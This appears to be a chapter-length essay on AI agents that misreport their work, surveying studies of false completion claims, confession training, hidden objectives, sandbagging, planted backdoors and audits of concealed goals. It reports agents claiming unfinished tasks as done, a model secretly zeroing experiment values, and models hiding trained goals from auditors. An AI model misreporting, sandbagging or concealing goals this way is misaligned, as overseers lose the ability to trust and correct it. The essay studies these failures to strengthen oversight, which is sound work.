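In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) studied failures reported by people who delegate work to agents. They collected 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities about AI tools, written between January 2025 and June 2026, and developed a taxonomy of 23 ways an agent can depart from what its user expected. They then used a language model to search the posts and found 6,623 reported failures. The fourth most common category, with 679 reports (10.3%), was execution misrepresentation, in which the agent gives a false account of its actions. One user wrote that an agent had reported updating 15 files, but the user later found that one hadn't changed.

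The 10.3% is a share of complaints, so it doesn't mean that agents misreport one task in ten. Users who believed a false report had no reason to complain about it. Complaints also don't match users' experience well. Mittal and colleagues showed examples of the failures to 73 experienced users. The share who had encountered each kind of failure had almost no correlation with how often that kind appeared on Reddit (0.03 on a scale from −1 to 1).

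The same users rated the more serious kinds of failure as harder to notice, and they rated execution misrepresentation as both serious and hard to catch. Only 14 to 17 people rated each kind, so the rating of any one kind is uncertain. But if the rating for execution misrepresentation is right, complaints probably undercount false reports more than visible annoyances such as flattery.

### Whether more capable agents admit less

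*CURA* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026) compared two agents that operate a desktop computer by looking at the screen, clicking and typing. Both attempted the same 361 tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark that automatically checks whether the agent achieved the required result. The stronger agent used the model qwen3.7-plus, and the weaker one was UI-TARS-1.5-7B.

| | Stronger agent | Weaker agent |
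|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 290 of 361 (80.3%) | 113 of 361 (31.3%) |
| Completion claims that were correct | 267 of 331 (80.7%) | 96 of 214 (44.9%) |
| Failed tasks that the agent claimed to have completed | 64 of 71 (90%) | 118 of 248 (48%) |
| Runs in which the agent declared failure | 0 | 142 |

Someone who knew how often the stronger agent succeeded would learn almost nothing from its claims of completion. It claimed completion in 92% of the tasks it solved and 90% of those it failed, a likelihood ratio of 1.02. Its precision, the share of its completion claims that were correct, was 80.7%, barely above its success rate of 80.3%. The weaker agent looks less believable when judged by precision because its claims were more often false, but they were more informative. It claimed completion in 85% of the tasks it solved and 48% of those it failed, a ratio of 1.79.

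The length of a run better predicted whether the stronger agent had succeeded. When it claimed completion within ten steps, it was right 88% of the time, compared with only 41% after more than fifty steps.

Kumar and colleagues write that greater capability improved the agent's work but removed its willingness to report trouble. Two agents are too few to establish this, because they also differ in training, instructions and surrounding software.

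The instructions alone could explain much of the result. The stronger agent's prompt told it to use the command for declaring failure only for errors it couldn't recover from, and not to second-guess an earlier stage of the system that had already judged whether the task was possible. That stage wrongly passed seven impossible tasks. In four of them, the agent concluded in its reasoning that the task was impossible but deferred to the earlier verdict. The earlier stage also refused 20 tasks as impossible and was right every time. The zero in the table leaves out these refusals because it covers only the part of the system that carried out the work.

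The weaker agent's 142 declared failures are also doubtful evidence of candour. It claimed completion in 214 of its 361 runs, leaving 147 without a claim, and it reached its 100-step limit in the same number of runs. This match suggests that nearly all the declared failures came from runs that had reached the limit. The agent may have reported failure only when it had no steps left, or the software may have recorded the failure for it.

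The file-review test offers a broader comparison, and it doesn't support the claim. Smyth and colleagues found no effect of capability on how often reports on incomplete reviews were misleading, within either the Claude or the GPT models. But all three GPT models misled more often than any of the three Claude models, possibly because of how their developers trained them or the programs they ran in.

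As an agent becomes more skilled, it could fail to admit a larger share of its mistakes without becoming less willing to admit them. An agent that notices a mistake can often fix it before it reports. As it gets better at this, a larger share of the remaining mistakes will be ones it hasn't noticed and so can't admit. An overseer would see more of the remaining mistakes go unadmitted, proportionally, even though the agent reported every mistake it knew about and couldn't fix.

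### Why a false report doesn't establish intent

In the file reviews, the agent had the information it needed to avoid a false claim, because its context showed which files its tools had read. This doesn't establish that it believed its review was incomplete when it wrote the report.

Smyth and colleagues gave a model a single proof with a defective step and asked whether it could sign the proof off. In some runs, the model restated the step in its correct form, approved the proof and said that it had checked the argument line by line. The researchers suggest that it recognised a familiar argument and reconstructed it from memory, though they can't confirm this. If so, the model's statement about checking was false, but it may not have noticed that its version of the step differed from the one in the proof.

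They also offer two explanations based on training, which the experiment did not test. Neither requires an intention to deceive. One is that the people or programs that score an agent's work during training can't always tell finished work from a convincing claim to have finished, so they may reward the claim and even mark down an honest report of a gap. The other is that the training tasks were easy enough that the agent always did the work it reported. Training would then never have distinguished doing the work from claiming to have done it, and the difference would appear only on longer tasks.

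The reasoning an agent writes while working can help an observer infer what it believed. In one failed desktop task, the stronger agent wrote "I should declare the task as infeasible" and then reported the task as done. This looks more like a lie than a skipped file does. But the agent was also instructed to accept the earlier stage's verdict, so it may have treated its own doubts as overruled. Kumar and colleagues found no evidence of strategic deception. Remarks about being stuck or needing another approach are even weaker evidence, because they appeared in 45% of successful runs as well as 83% of failed ones.

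A better test of intent would vary what the agent gains by hiding its mistakes. An opportunistic agent should admit more gaps if it learns that the overseer will compare its report with the log, because hiding them is more likely to fail. An agent that has lost track of what it read has no such reason to admit more, although the warning might prompt it to check more carefully. None of these studies varied the chance of detection or the consequences of admitting a mistake, so their results fit either kind of agent.

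The overseer can decide whether to stop the agent this week without knowing why it failed to admit mistakes, since m counts every such failure, whatever its cause. But she needs to know the cause to choose a remedy. If the housing agent loses track of which tenants it reached, its developers could have the phone system add the list of answered calls to every report. That list wouldn't stop an opportunistic agent from concealing something it doesn't cover, such as what the tenants said about the mould.

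## Training AI systems to admit mistakes

Developers can also try to lower an agent's missed-admission rate by training it to confess. *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an experiment in which OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to write a confession after its main answer. In the confession, the model reports how well the answer followed its instructions.

### How confession training works

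In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The grader is often another AI model. Confession training adds a second output with its own grader:

1. The model answers the user. Graders score the answer on correctness, style, helpfulness, safety and other qualities.
2. A system message, which comes from the developer and not the user, asks for a confession. The model lists every explicit and implicit instruction that the answer should have followed, states whether it followed each one, and notes any ambiguities or difficult judgement calls.
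3. A separate judge model scores the confession for completeness and accuracy.
4. This score counts only towards the confession. The score for the answer stays the same, whatever the model admits.

Suppose that during training the housing agent puts a mould complaint at the bottom of its ranking and the grader misses the mistake. If the agent then admits it, it keeps its full score for the ranking and also earns a good score for the confession. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, compare this to a tip line that rewards wrongdoers for turning themselves in and lets them keep what they gained. During training, the method sets c to zero in the condition for admitting a mistake, c ≤ d × C, and adds a reward for telling the truth.

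The agent still has a reason to avoid faults that the grader would notice, because those lower the score for its answer. But it keeps whatever it gains from faults the grader misses, even after confessing to them. OpenAI acknowledges that confessions reveal bad behaviour but do not prevent it. The protection for confessing also ends with training, so an overseer who receives a confession from a deployed agent may still switch it off.

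### Why a fallible judge might still reward honesty

A model that can fool the grader of its answers might also fool the judge of its confessions. Let v be the chance that the judge accepts a true admission, and s the chance that it accepts a false denial. A model that has broken a rule then earns more by confessing if

v > s

Barak and colleagues give the example of a hard programming task where the model has a 10% chance of writing a program that works and a 50% chance of passing the tests by cheating, so cheating earns the higher average score for the answer. Once it has cheated, even if a false denial would fool the judge half the time, the model does better by confessing if the judge accepts true admissions more than half the time. They expect judges usually will, because a model that cheated can show how it did so, and verifying one stated fault is easier than searching an answer for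 every possible fault. The judge also doesn't need to know in advance whether the model broke a rule, so developers can use the method on ordinary training tasks.

OpenAI tested the idea with a deliberately weak judge. The model had to write text with a set number of words in each sentence, and the judge was bad at counting. The model learned to put the required number after each sentence, such as "(12)", whatever the real count was. As training went on, the judge caught fewer of the wrong counts in the answers. The same judge also graded the confessions, but these became more accurate, until the model admitted nearly every failure.

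The experiment didn't include a model that learned the same trick without being rewarded for confessions, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the confession training. Learning the trick might itself make a model better at describing it.

### What the 4.4% figure means

OpenAI ran the trained model on tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, including cheating, made-up facts and broken instructions. Averaged across the tests, the model both broke an instruction and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. This is a share of all cases, including those where the model had nothing to confess. Quartz incorrectly reported it as the share of rule-breaking cases in which the model fails to confess. To get that share, we have to divide the 4.4% by the share of cases in which the model broke an instruction.

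| Share of cases in which the model broke an instruction | Missed-admission rate |
|---|---|
| 5% | 88% |
| 10% | 44% |
| 24.4% | 18% |
| 50% | 8.8% |

The same 4.4% could therefore come from a model that hides almost everything or from one that hides very little. The housing overseer's break-even rate is 18%, so 4.4% would be good enough for that overseer only if the model broke instructions in at least 24.4% of cases.

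Figures for one group of tests allow a direct calculation. *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth*, a summary of the research by the education company DeepLearning.AI, gives the results of five tests for hallucination, in which a model states something made up as fact:

| | Confessed | Did not confess |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated | 39.2% | 2.9% |
| Did not hallucinate | 11% | 42.2% |

The missed-admission rate here is 2.9 / (39.2 + 2.9), or 6.9%. This is approximate because the four figures add up to only 95.3%. If all the remaining cases were missed admissions, the rate would be 16%. The model did worse on other tests. It confessed to at least half of its misbehaviour in 11 of the 12 tests, and to less than half in the other. eWEEK's *OpenAI Unveils 'Confessions' Method to Make AI Models Honest* reports that it confessed nearly 90% of the time on some tests of cheating, a missed-admission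 rate of just over 10%.

If the housing agent failed to admit 6.9% of its faults, a report of "no fault" would be enough for the overseer to let it continue. Its confessions would be much less reliable. In the hallucination tests, the model confessed in 21% of the cases where it had done nothing wrong. With the same rate of false confessions and a 10% chance of a fault, only one in three of the housing agent's confessions would be true. The overseer would need to have each confession checked before undoing a week's ranking.

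These rates are far below the 80% that Smyth and colleagues found in file reviews, but training isn't the only difference between the tests. The file reviewers wrote ordinary reports, while OpenAI's model had to go through its instructions one by one. A model without this training can also admit what it did when asked a specific question. In a 2026 case study by Anthropic, Gemini 3.1 Pro objected to an AI experiment and secretly replaced some of the experiment's key values with zeros. It let the run appear successful and disclosed the change only when someone asked it directly.

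### What the training changed

In January 2026, Barak and colleagues compared a model's confessions from before and after a newer round of training. A judge who knew which bad behaviour each test looked for sorted the confessions by how they addressed that behaviour. Training made little difference when the model had behaved well. When it had behaved badly, its confessions after training less often expressed uncertainty and more often listed the behaviour as a failure to follow an instruction.

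One test, which measures sandbagging (deliberate underperformance), seemed to show the opposite. The model learns that it won't be deployed if it scores above 50%, so it has a reason to answer badly. After training, the share of full confessions fell. When the researchers read the confessions, they found that most of the missed cases were borderline. The model admitted that it had submitted wrong answers but didn't say that it had done so to stay under the limit. An overseer would most need to know that reason, because wrong answers may only mean that a model is bad at the task, but a model that fails on purpose to get itself deployed is much more dangerous.

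It isn't clear that the training made the model more honest. OpenAI reports that almost all the confessions that the model still missed after training came from real confusion, such as ambiguous instructions or mistakes it hadn't noticed. Its researchers also found no deliberate omissions among the untrained model's missed confessions. The tests gave the model reasons to misbehave in its answer, but no obvious reason to hide the misbehavior in its confession. If the untrained model wasn't lying, it probably improved by reporting more thoroughly. More thorough reports still help the overseer, but they don't show how the training would affect an agent that had a reason to hide its misbehavior.

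Barak and colleagues also compared confessions with a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. They gave monitors, AI models that check another model's behaviour, the reasoning, the confession or both. In many tests, the monitors did worse with the confession than with the reasoning, although most of these tests asked whether a hint or bias had influenced the answer, not whether the model had done wrong. Confessions helped on some tests. They also work when a model writes no reasoning, which could matter if future models reason in ways that people can't read. But confessions follow a fixed form, so a model may honestly answer every question on the form while its reasoning mentions a problem that nobody thought to ask about.

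All these results come from small-scale training. Barak and colleagues said they planned to build confessions into the training of OpenAI's products, but they did not report using the method in a released model.

### From admitting false answers to revealing secret objectives

To learn whether training can overcome a reason to lie, researchers need a model that lies without that training. *Spilling the Beans* (Li, Phuong and Tan, 2025) used GPT-4.1 with instructions to keep a secret.

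A method called self-report fine-tuning starts with 385 school-level questions. Each appears twice in the training data, once with a correct answer and once with a false one. The user then asks whether the answer was true, and the model truthfully says yes or no. The 770 examples contain nothing about goals or secrets. The model learns to produce both the answers and the admissions, so it practises giving false answers and then admitting they were false.

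Li and colleagues then gave the model four longer tasks, each with a hidden objective. In one, it booked travel for visitors to a conference but had to favour American Airlines even though its flights were far more expensive. In another, it planned a day trip while secretly sharing a user's location with an outsider. The researchers instructed the model to keep the objective secret. Control runs had the same ordinary task and no hidden objective. The researchers did 20 runs of each kind per task and questioned the model ten times about each run.

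When Li and colleagues asked the original GPT-4.1 directly whether it had a secret objective, it always denied having one. The trained model nearly always admitted it, and it falsely claimed to have one in at most 1% of the control cases. The F1 score, which is high only if the model admits most hidden objectives and most of its admissions are true, rose from 0 to 0.98. On three of the four tasks, a monitor that read the conversations detected none of the hidden objectives.

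The wording of the question mattered. Two questions about whether the model was causing harm gave F1 scores of only 0.32 and 0.55. Some of the objectives weren't obviously harmful, and Li and colleagues suspect that earlier training had also made the model reluctant to call itself harmful.

They next asked what the objective was and counted how many of its three main details the model revealed. The trained model gave between 28% and 100% of the details, depending on the task, and the original model gave none. When the instructions also supplied an innocent cover story, the results held on three of the four tasks.

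The size of the improvement depends partly on the model. Claude Sonnet 4 revealed up to 40% of the details without any such training. It revealed all of them when the researchers started its answer with "My secret objective is" and let it finish the sentence. This worked much less well when Claude had a cover story.

Two features of the experiment limit what it can show about goals. First, the hidden objective was written in the model's instructions, so the model could report it by repeating what it had read, whether or not it had acted on it. An agent that picks up a goal during training has no such text to repeat and may not be able to describe the goal at all. Second, the model was instructed to keep the objective secret, and the training made it less obedient. When a user's request conflicted with a system instruction, the original model followed the system instruction 72% of the time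 and the trained model 61%. Some of the confessions may therefore reflect weaker obedience rather than greater honesty. Li and colleagues doubt that this is the main cause, but they call for tests in which confessing breaks no instruction.

The researchers also changed the training data to find out what made the method work. In one version, they supplied the false answers and taught the model only to admit that those answers were false. This model revealed no details of its objective on any task. The original GPT-4.1 could already tell whether such answers were true 99% of the time, so there was little for this training to correct. The full method first taught the model to give false answers, which made it less truthful, and then taught it to admit them. Honesty training seems to carry over to new situations mainly when it corrects dishonesty the model would otherwise show. This is another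 reason to doubt that OpenAI's training made its model more honest, since that model already confessed without deliberate omissions.

In another version, Li and colleagues used very hard questions that the model consistently got wrong. Most of the benefit disappeared when they trained the model to say its answers were wrong, which contradicted its beliefs, but much of it returned when they trained the model to say what it believed, that its answers were right. The model carried over the habit of reporting its beliefs more than the habit of giving correct reports.

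### How researchers can tell that a model knows the truth

Wang and colleagues at Anthropic compared many ways to make models more honest. They counted any statement a model believed to be false as a lie, even if the model didn't intend to deceive. This required evidence of what each model believed, which they collected separately for each of five test settings.

| What the model does | Evidence that it knows the truth |
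|---|---|
| Gives wrong answers when the user implies a harmful purpose | Answers the same questions correctly when the user asks neutrally |
| Says false things under pressure from a role, such as campaign worker | Gives the true answer in a separate conversation without the pressure |
| Follows a coded instruction but denies knowing of one | Obeys new instructions written in the same code |
| Does maths badly unless the prompt contains a password | Solves the same problems at least 75% of the time with the password |
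| Hides a goal that it learned in training | Sometimes describes the goal if researchers write the start of its answer |

The evidence is weaker for the last two. Without the password, the model might believe its wrong solutions are right. When allowed to continue the conversation, it said its solution was wrong in 77% of the cases where the solution was wrong, but also in 40% of the cases where it was right. Wang and colleagues aren't sure how well the model with the hidden goal understands what it is hiding, so they don't know how high an honesty score is possible.

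They also argue that, in all five settings, if the honesty training made a model more truthful, the model must already have known the truth, because the training used none of the facts in the tests.

The training examples show a model with deceptive instructions, such as a car adviser told to play down brake problems. When the user asks about hidden goals or an earlier lie, the model admits everything. On average, the models answered honestly 27% of the time before this training and 52% after it. Adding a prompt that asked for complete honesty raised the figure to 65%. Training on unrelated material, such as computer code, had a clearly smaller effect, so the improvement wasn't just a loss of the ability to lie.

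Results varied widely around the average. The combination reached about 80% or more in the first three settings in the table. With the hidden goal, honesty training reached only 36%, and prompting alone reached 10%.

Wang and colleagues also tried to detect lies by showing a model its own earlier conversation and asking whether it contained anything false. They measured success by the chance that the detector rates a randomly chosen lie as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest answer, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The original models scored 0.82, and the best version with honesty training scored 0.88. Even models trained to lie about something often recognised the lie when it was quoted in a new conversation. But the researchers had not tried to build models that would defend their lies consistently, and such models might hide their lies better.

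Confessions are appealing partly because they are separate from the main answer, so training that encourages a model to mislead in its answers might leave its confessions honest. Wang and colleagues tried to create a similar separation by training models to use an honest-only mode. The models still sometimes lied in that mode, and the result was no better than making the model more honest in general. OpenAI's confession training used reinforcement learning on a stronger model, so it may work better, but its tests did not include a model that was trying to deceive in its confession.

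### Faults that no judge can recognise

Confession training may not reward the admissions an overseer most needs, which are those of faults she has no other way to discover. When the word counts were wrong, the weak judge missed the error in the answer but could confirm it once the model pointed it out, so v was higher than s. But suppose the housing agent has learned to aim at closing tickets, and this week's ranking would look the same if it aimed to reduce danger. If the agent admits its real aim, the judge finds nothing in the ranking to support the admission and may mark it as inaccurate. If the agent denies it, the judge sees no reason to object. Then v could be close to 0 and s close to 1, and the training would reward the false denial.

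The agent would then admit such a fault only if its honesty about other faults carried over. Some evidence suggests that this happens. The coded instruction in Wang and colleagues' test stands in for knowledge that an overseer lacks, because someone who can't read the code can't tell whether the model is lying about it. The honesty training included no examples of the code, yet with the right prompt the models became honest about it most of the time. In *Spilling the Beans*, honesty carried over from school questions to secret objectives. *Training Agents to Self-Report Misbehavior* trained agents to raise an alarm when they deceived someone. According to a summary by the research programme MATS, this carried over from misbehaviour the agents were instructed to carry out to harmful goals they pursued on their own.

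OpenAI researchers have also trained models for good behaviour in general. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) trained models on realistic scenarios and saw improvements on dozens of tests outside the areas they had trained on. But someone could score all of those tests, so they don't show whether the training also reduces faults that nobody can recognise.

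Honesty training reached only 36% on the hidden-goal test, which is the closest to the case that worries the overseer. Another warning comes from *Introspection Adapters* (2026). An adapter is a small set of extra weights that changes how a model behaves. The researchers trained one adapter on many models with known, planted behaviours to make each model describe its own behaviour. An auditor can then add the adapter to a new model and ask what that model has learned.

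Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, tried such an adapter on seven versions of the model Qwen3-14B with hidden behaviours, such as switching to French after a trigger word or slipping a poisonous ingredient into fish recipes. The model reported some behaviours correctly nearly every time and others never. For those it never reported correctly, it gave no sign of uncertainty and described a wrong behaviour more than 95% of the time. An auditor who doesn't know what the model has learned can't tell from the report whether it is true.

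Kutsyk and Zieliński had more success when they trained a separate adapter for each model. The adapters found the hidden behaviour in all seven models and produced about half as many false reports. To build such an adapter, the auditor needs the data the developers used to train the behaviour. The housing overseer would have to get this data from the agent's developers, and the adapter would help only if the fault came from that part of the training.

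The judge's errors could also weaken the effect. Li and colleagues reversed one in ten of the admissions in their training data, so the model sometimes learned to defend a false answer or disown a true one. The model became less honest about its hidden objectives. A confession judge that can't recognise some faults would add errors of this kind. If the judge missed a fault the agent knew about, the agent would learn to match the judge's verdict rather than report the fault.

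The housing overseer can measure m only on faults that someone can recognise. Suppose she finds that the agent fails to admit 7% of those, and that it never admits the ones nobody can recognise. If these make up a share u of its serious faults, its true missed-admission rate is

m = 0.07(1 − u) + u

This reaches her break-even rate of 18% when u is about 12%. If u is larger, she should stop the agent even when it reports no fault, but she would still measure a missed-admission rate of 7%.

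## How an overseer can check claims about goals and value judgements

An agent that aims to close tickets may produce the same ranking as one that aims to reduce danger, so the overseer needs other evidence about the agent's goal. An agent with nothing to hide might supply that evidence itself. Economists have worked out when a party that can prove good news will volunteer it, and what others can infer when it says nothing.

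### When silence is bad news

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) describes a seller with closed boxes that hold up to 100 apples each. The seller knows how many apples are in each box. Buyers can count them after the sale, so he can't get away with a false label, but he can leave the box unlabelled or write something vague, such as "at least three apples".

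A seller with 100 apples will say so, because that brings the highest price. Buyers can therefore infer that an unlabelled box holds at most 99. A seller with 99 then does better by saying so than by letting buyers assume he has fewer, so an unlabelled box holds at most 98. The same reasoning continues down to zero, so buyers treat an unlabelled box as empty and "at least three" as exactly three, and every seller with any apples reveals how many he has.

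In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) proves a similar result for a salesman who can conceal any of his data but can't misreport them. If the buyer can tell when something is missing, she assumes the worst about it, so the salesman's best strategy is to disclose everything. In the same way, if the phone system gives the housing agent a record of every tenant the agent reaches, and the agent sends the overseer 28 records for a list of 40, the overseer can conclude that the agent didn't reach the other 12.

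An overseer can learn from an agent's failure to prove a claim only if the agent could prove it if it were true. Grossman contrasts a doctor's class standing, which a patient can look up, with the boast "I am the best ulcer doctor in the world", which is too vague to verify. Even an agent with the right goals can't prove "my goals are yours", so the overseer learns nothing from the lack of proof.

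The overseer also has to know what evidence the agent holds. Suppose that in 60% of weeks the agent surveys tenants about whether the crews went to the most dangerous homes first, and that half of these surveys come back favourable. The agent forwards the favourable ones and withholds the rest. In 100 weeks, the overseer receives 30 surveys and hears nothing 70 times. In 40 of those silent weeks there was no survey, and in 30 the agent withheld a bad one. If she can't tell these weeks apart, there is a 43% chance that the agent withheld a bad survey in any given silent week. If she requires a survey every week, silence always means that the agent withheld a bad one. Milgrom calls his version of this assumption extreme, because his buyer can verify even the statement "I have reported everything I know".

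### Random checks

The overseer may have to spend resources to check claims that the agent won't prove. Townsend (1979), in *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*, studied two parties who share a risk when only one of them knows how much it has earned and the other can pay to find out. If they must decide in advance which reports will always be checked, the best contract in his model checks reports of low earnings and accepts reports of high ones, because a party could reduce what it owes by falsely reporting low earnings.

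"No fault" is the report the housing agent could gain by faking. The overseer may hear it nearly every week, and checking it every time would use up much of the time the agent saves her. Townsend shows that random checks can do better than a fixed rule, because the threat of a check still keeps the reporting party honest and the parties save the cost of the checks they skip.

In the earlier example, the agent confessed once the chance of detection reached 20%. If a full check always finds a hidden mistake, the overseer needs to check only ten "no fault" reports in 50 weeks. If she doubled the penalty for hiding, five would be enough. In Townsend's model, the chance of a check can fall almost to zero if there is no limit to how badly off a liar can be made. The overseer can't go that far, because her penalties are limited and may matter little to the agent.

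The overseer also has to carry out the checks she planned. If the checks work, the agent reports honestly, so on any given Friday she expects to find nothing and has a reason to skip the check. Once the agent expects her to skip it, the plan no longer deters dishonest reports. Townsend's parties agree beforehand on the odds of a check, then let something like a draw from an urn decide each time. She could do the same by choosing the weeks at random.

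Random checks still require a fact that someone can find. The overseer can go through the week's files to learn whether the agent hid a mould complaint, but she can't learn from them whether it ranked a damp flat first for the sake of the children living there.

### Taking a value judgement apart

Suppose the agent ranks a damp flat above a noisy water pump that keeps a nurse awake after her night shifts. It explains, "I put damp above noise because of children's health." This explanation of a value judgement combines several claims, and each needs its own check.

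| Part of the explanation | What the agent claims | How the overseer can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | Children live in the flat, and the damp could make them ill | Look at tenancy records and inspect the flat |
| Weights | Children's health counts for more than a nurse's sleep | Compare the weights with city policy, or decide for herself |
| Cause | These weights put the damp flat first | Change the facts and see how the ranking changes |

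An overseer cannot establish by inspection that the weights are right. Where city policy doesn't specify them, the overseer or the council has to choose, however honest the agent is.

The claim about the cause can be false even when the facts are correct and the city approves of the weights. The agent may have put the damp flat first because that repair takes half a day and the pump takes three days. This week the result is the same, but the next family with damp may need a three-day repair, and the agent would then leave them waiting.

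### Testing a stated reason

The overseer can test the reason by changing one fact at a time. She makes four versions of the damp request, with or without children in the flat and with a repair time of half a day or three days. She puts each version into the same queue, with 39 other requests, and has the agent rank the queue in a fresh session. These invented results show what she might see:

| Version of the damp request | Rank if children's health decides | Rank if quick repairs decide |
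|---|---|---|
| Children, half a day | 3 | 3 |
| No children, half a day | 19 | 4 |
| Children, three days | 5 | 22 |
| No children, three days | 21 | 23 |

The original request, in the first row, ranks third in both cases, so the real ranking couldn't distinguish between them. If children's health decides the ranking, removing the children but keeping the same repair time lowers the request by 16 places, and lengthening the repair but keeping the children lowers it by only two. If the agent favours quick repairs, removing the children lowers the request by one place and lengthening the repair lowers it by 19. In that second case, the agent's stated reason would be false, or at best a small part of the truth.

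The versions must differ only in the fact being tested. If the overseer deletes the children from the tenancy record but leaves "my daughter coughs all night" in the tenant's message, the message still reveals that the tenant has a child. She should also use many requests and run each version more than once, since a model's answers vary between runs.

A change in rank shows that children matter to the agent, but it doesn't show that their health is the reason. The agent may instead want fewer calls, perhaps because families complain more. To separate these explanations, the overseer can repeat the test with a broken cupboard door. If the agent cares about health, children should raise the rank of damp much more than that of the door. If it wants to avoid complaints, children may raise both ranks.

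The test can also reject a true reason. Suppose the damp flat is close to its legal deadline, and either the deadline or the children would be enough to put it near the top. Removing the children changes nothing, because the deadline alone keeps the request there. The overseer would see the children's effect only if she also moved the deadline.

### Comparing reported weights with actual choices

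Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, ran a large experiment on the same principle. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to choose on behalf of 100 characters, each with one kind of choice to make. "Macbeth", for example, always chose between condos, and "Thor" between refrigerators. Each pair of options differed in five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height. For each character, they gave every attribute a random weight from −100 to 100, so Macbeth was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones. The training data included 50 of each character's choices but not the weights.

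Plunkett and colleagues then had the models make 50 new choices for each character and used regression to estimate the weights behind those choices. In separate conversations, they asked the models to report the weights. These conversations didn't include the earlier choices, so the models couldn't infer the weights from them.

| Correlation between reported and actual weights | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
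|---|---|---|
| Original models, asked to guess | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| After learning the choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| After further training in reporting weights | 0.74 | 0.75 |

For the further training, the researchers showed the models the correct weights for half the characters and tested them on the other half. Training on all 100 characters also improved reports about new characters whose preferences the researchers had not planted, raising the correlation from 0.46 to 0.71 in GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 in GPT-4o-mini. The highest figure that Plunkett and colleagues cite for people is about 0.80.

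Even with these correlations, many reports could be wrong. If the weights followed a bell curve around zero, a model with a correlation of 0.5 would report a weight's direction correctly about two times in three, and a model with a correlation of 0.75 would do so 77% of the time. An overseer shouldn't accept a single stated reason on this evidence alone, but she can use the reports to decide which reasons to test first. Plunkett and colleagues similarly suggest that researchers treat the reports as hypotheses to investigate.

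Other studies compare a model's stated preferences with those it reveals by choosing. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) defines stated preferences as the principles a model gives in answer to general questions, and revealed preferences as the pattern of its decisions in concrete scenarios. These scenarios can be hypothetical, in which case the model's choice has no consequences for it. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) describes a stricter test of twenty models from ten providers, in which each model had to carry out the tasks it chose. All twenty had similar preferences over questions and occupational tasks. The paper also cites earlier work that found a substantial gap between the values models state and the actions they take.

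### What has to hold for the test to work

The overseer can use the agent's behaviour to verify a value judgement only if:

1. the claim predicts how the agent will behave;
2. she has evidence that the agent did not select;
3. the agent behaves in tests as it does at work;
4. she fixed the standard for passing before she saw the results.

"I weigh every tenant's wellbeing fairly" predicts nothing, because the agent could say it about any ranking. The overseer can ask for a specific prediction, such as how many places the damp request would fall if no children lived in the flat. She should get the answer before she runs the test, in a session where the agent can't see its own rankings.

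Selected evidence can make a false reason look true. In Milgrom's model, a buyer can take in only a few of a salesman's many observations, and in one equilibrium the salesman always reports the most favourable ones. Suppose the agent ranked 400 requests this year, and 40 of these rankings contradict its stated reason. If the agent picks ten examples for the overseer, it can leave out all 40. If she draws ten at random, she still has about a one in three chance of missing them all, but if she draws 30, the chance falls to about 4%.

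An agent may also notice the test. Four nearly identical requests from the same address would look odd, and a made-up address might be missing from the housing register. Researchers have deliberately built a model whose feedback depends on its audience. It gives only positive feedback to people from Anthropic and behaves normally with everyone else, so an auditor who never mentioned Anthropic could find nothing wrong.

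One proposed remedy is to change a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text, so that it doesn't act on its suspicion during the test. This is called steering. *Latent Introspection* (2026) warns that the remedy may depend on whether models can detect the steering, and finds that sometimes they can. The housing overseer has a simpler option. She can use real requests from past years and compare the test results with live rankings, for example when a family moves out and a couple without children reports the same damp.

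The overseer should set the standard before she sees the results. For example, she might accept the agent's stated reason only if removing the children lowers the request by at least ten places on average and lengthening the repair lowers it by no more than three. If she chooses the standard afterwards, she can make almost any result fit. If removing the children lowers the request by four places, she could call that a clear effect or a negligible one, depending on whether she wants to keep the agent.

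An overseer needs to choose the test method, as well as the pass mark, before seeing the results. *Mind the Gap* (2026) compared the values that models endorsed in the abstract with the choices they made in scenarios, and varied whether they could give a neutral answer. When models could be neutral about their stated values but had to choose in the scenarios, the value rankings from the two parts agreed much more closely. When they could also be neutral in the scenarios, many consistently answered that it depended or that they had no preference, and the correlation fell to around zero or below. A researcher who chose the method after seeing these results could report either that models mostly follow their stated values or that they don't follow them at all.

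Even if all four conditions hold, the overseer has verified the reason only for requests like those she tested. An agent that favours children's health in an ordinary week might prioritise something else when a storm floods 200 flats.

### Searching for a goal the agent doesn't mention

To test a stated reason, an overseer starts from the agent's claim. If the agent keeps a goal to itself, the overseer has no claim to start from and has to work out what to look for. In 2025, Anthropic held a blind audit of a model that its researchers had trained to exploit flaws in how its work was scored and to conceal this objective. Three of the four auditing teams found the objective without knowing what they were looking for, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

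Four teams are too few to give a reliable success rate, and a team that knows the answer can't repeat the exercise. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore replaced the people with an AI investigator, a version of Claude Haiku 4.5, and gave it 56 models to audit. Each model had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. The researchers planted the behaviour by training each model on either conversations that demonstrated it or documents that described it.

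At first, many of the models confessed when asked. To make them harder to audit, the researchers trained them to stop confessing, again in two ways. One method showed the models only suitable denials, and the other also penalised confessions. The investigator then questioned each model and named ten behaviours it suspected, and the audit succeeded if any of them was right.

The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of audits with ordinary conversation alone. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. It used a second model to write many varied openings, which the target continued as plain text, outside the usual conversation format. Tools that examined a model's internal activity did less well. One steered models towards honesty and lowered the success rate to 22.3%, partly because the steered models often reported faults they didn't have, which sent the investigator after false leads.

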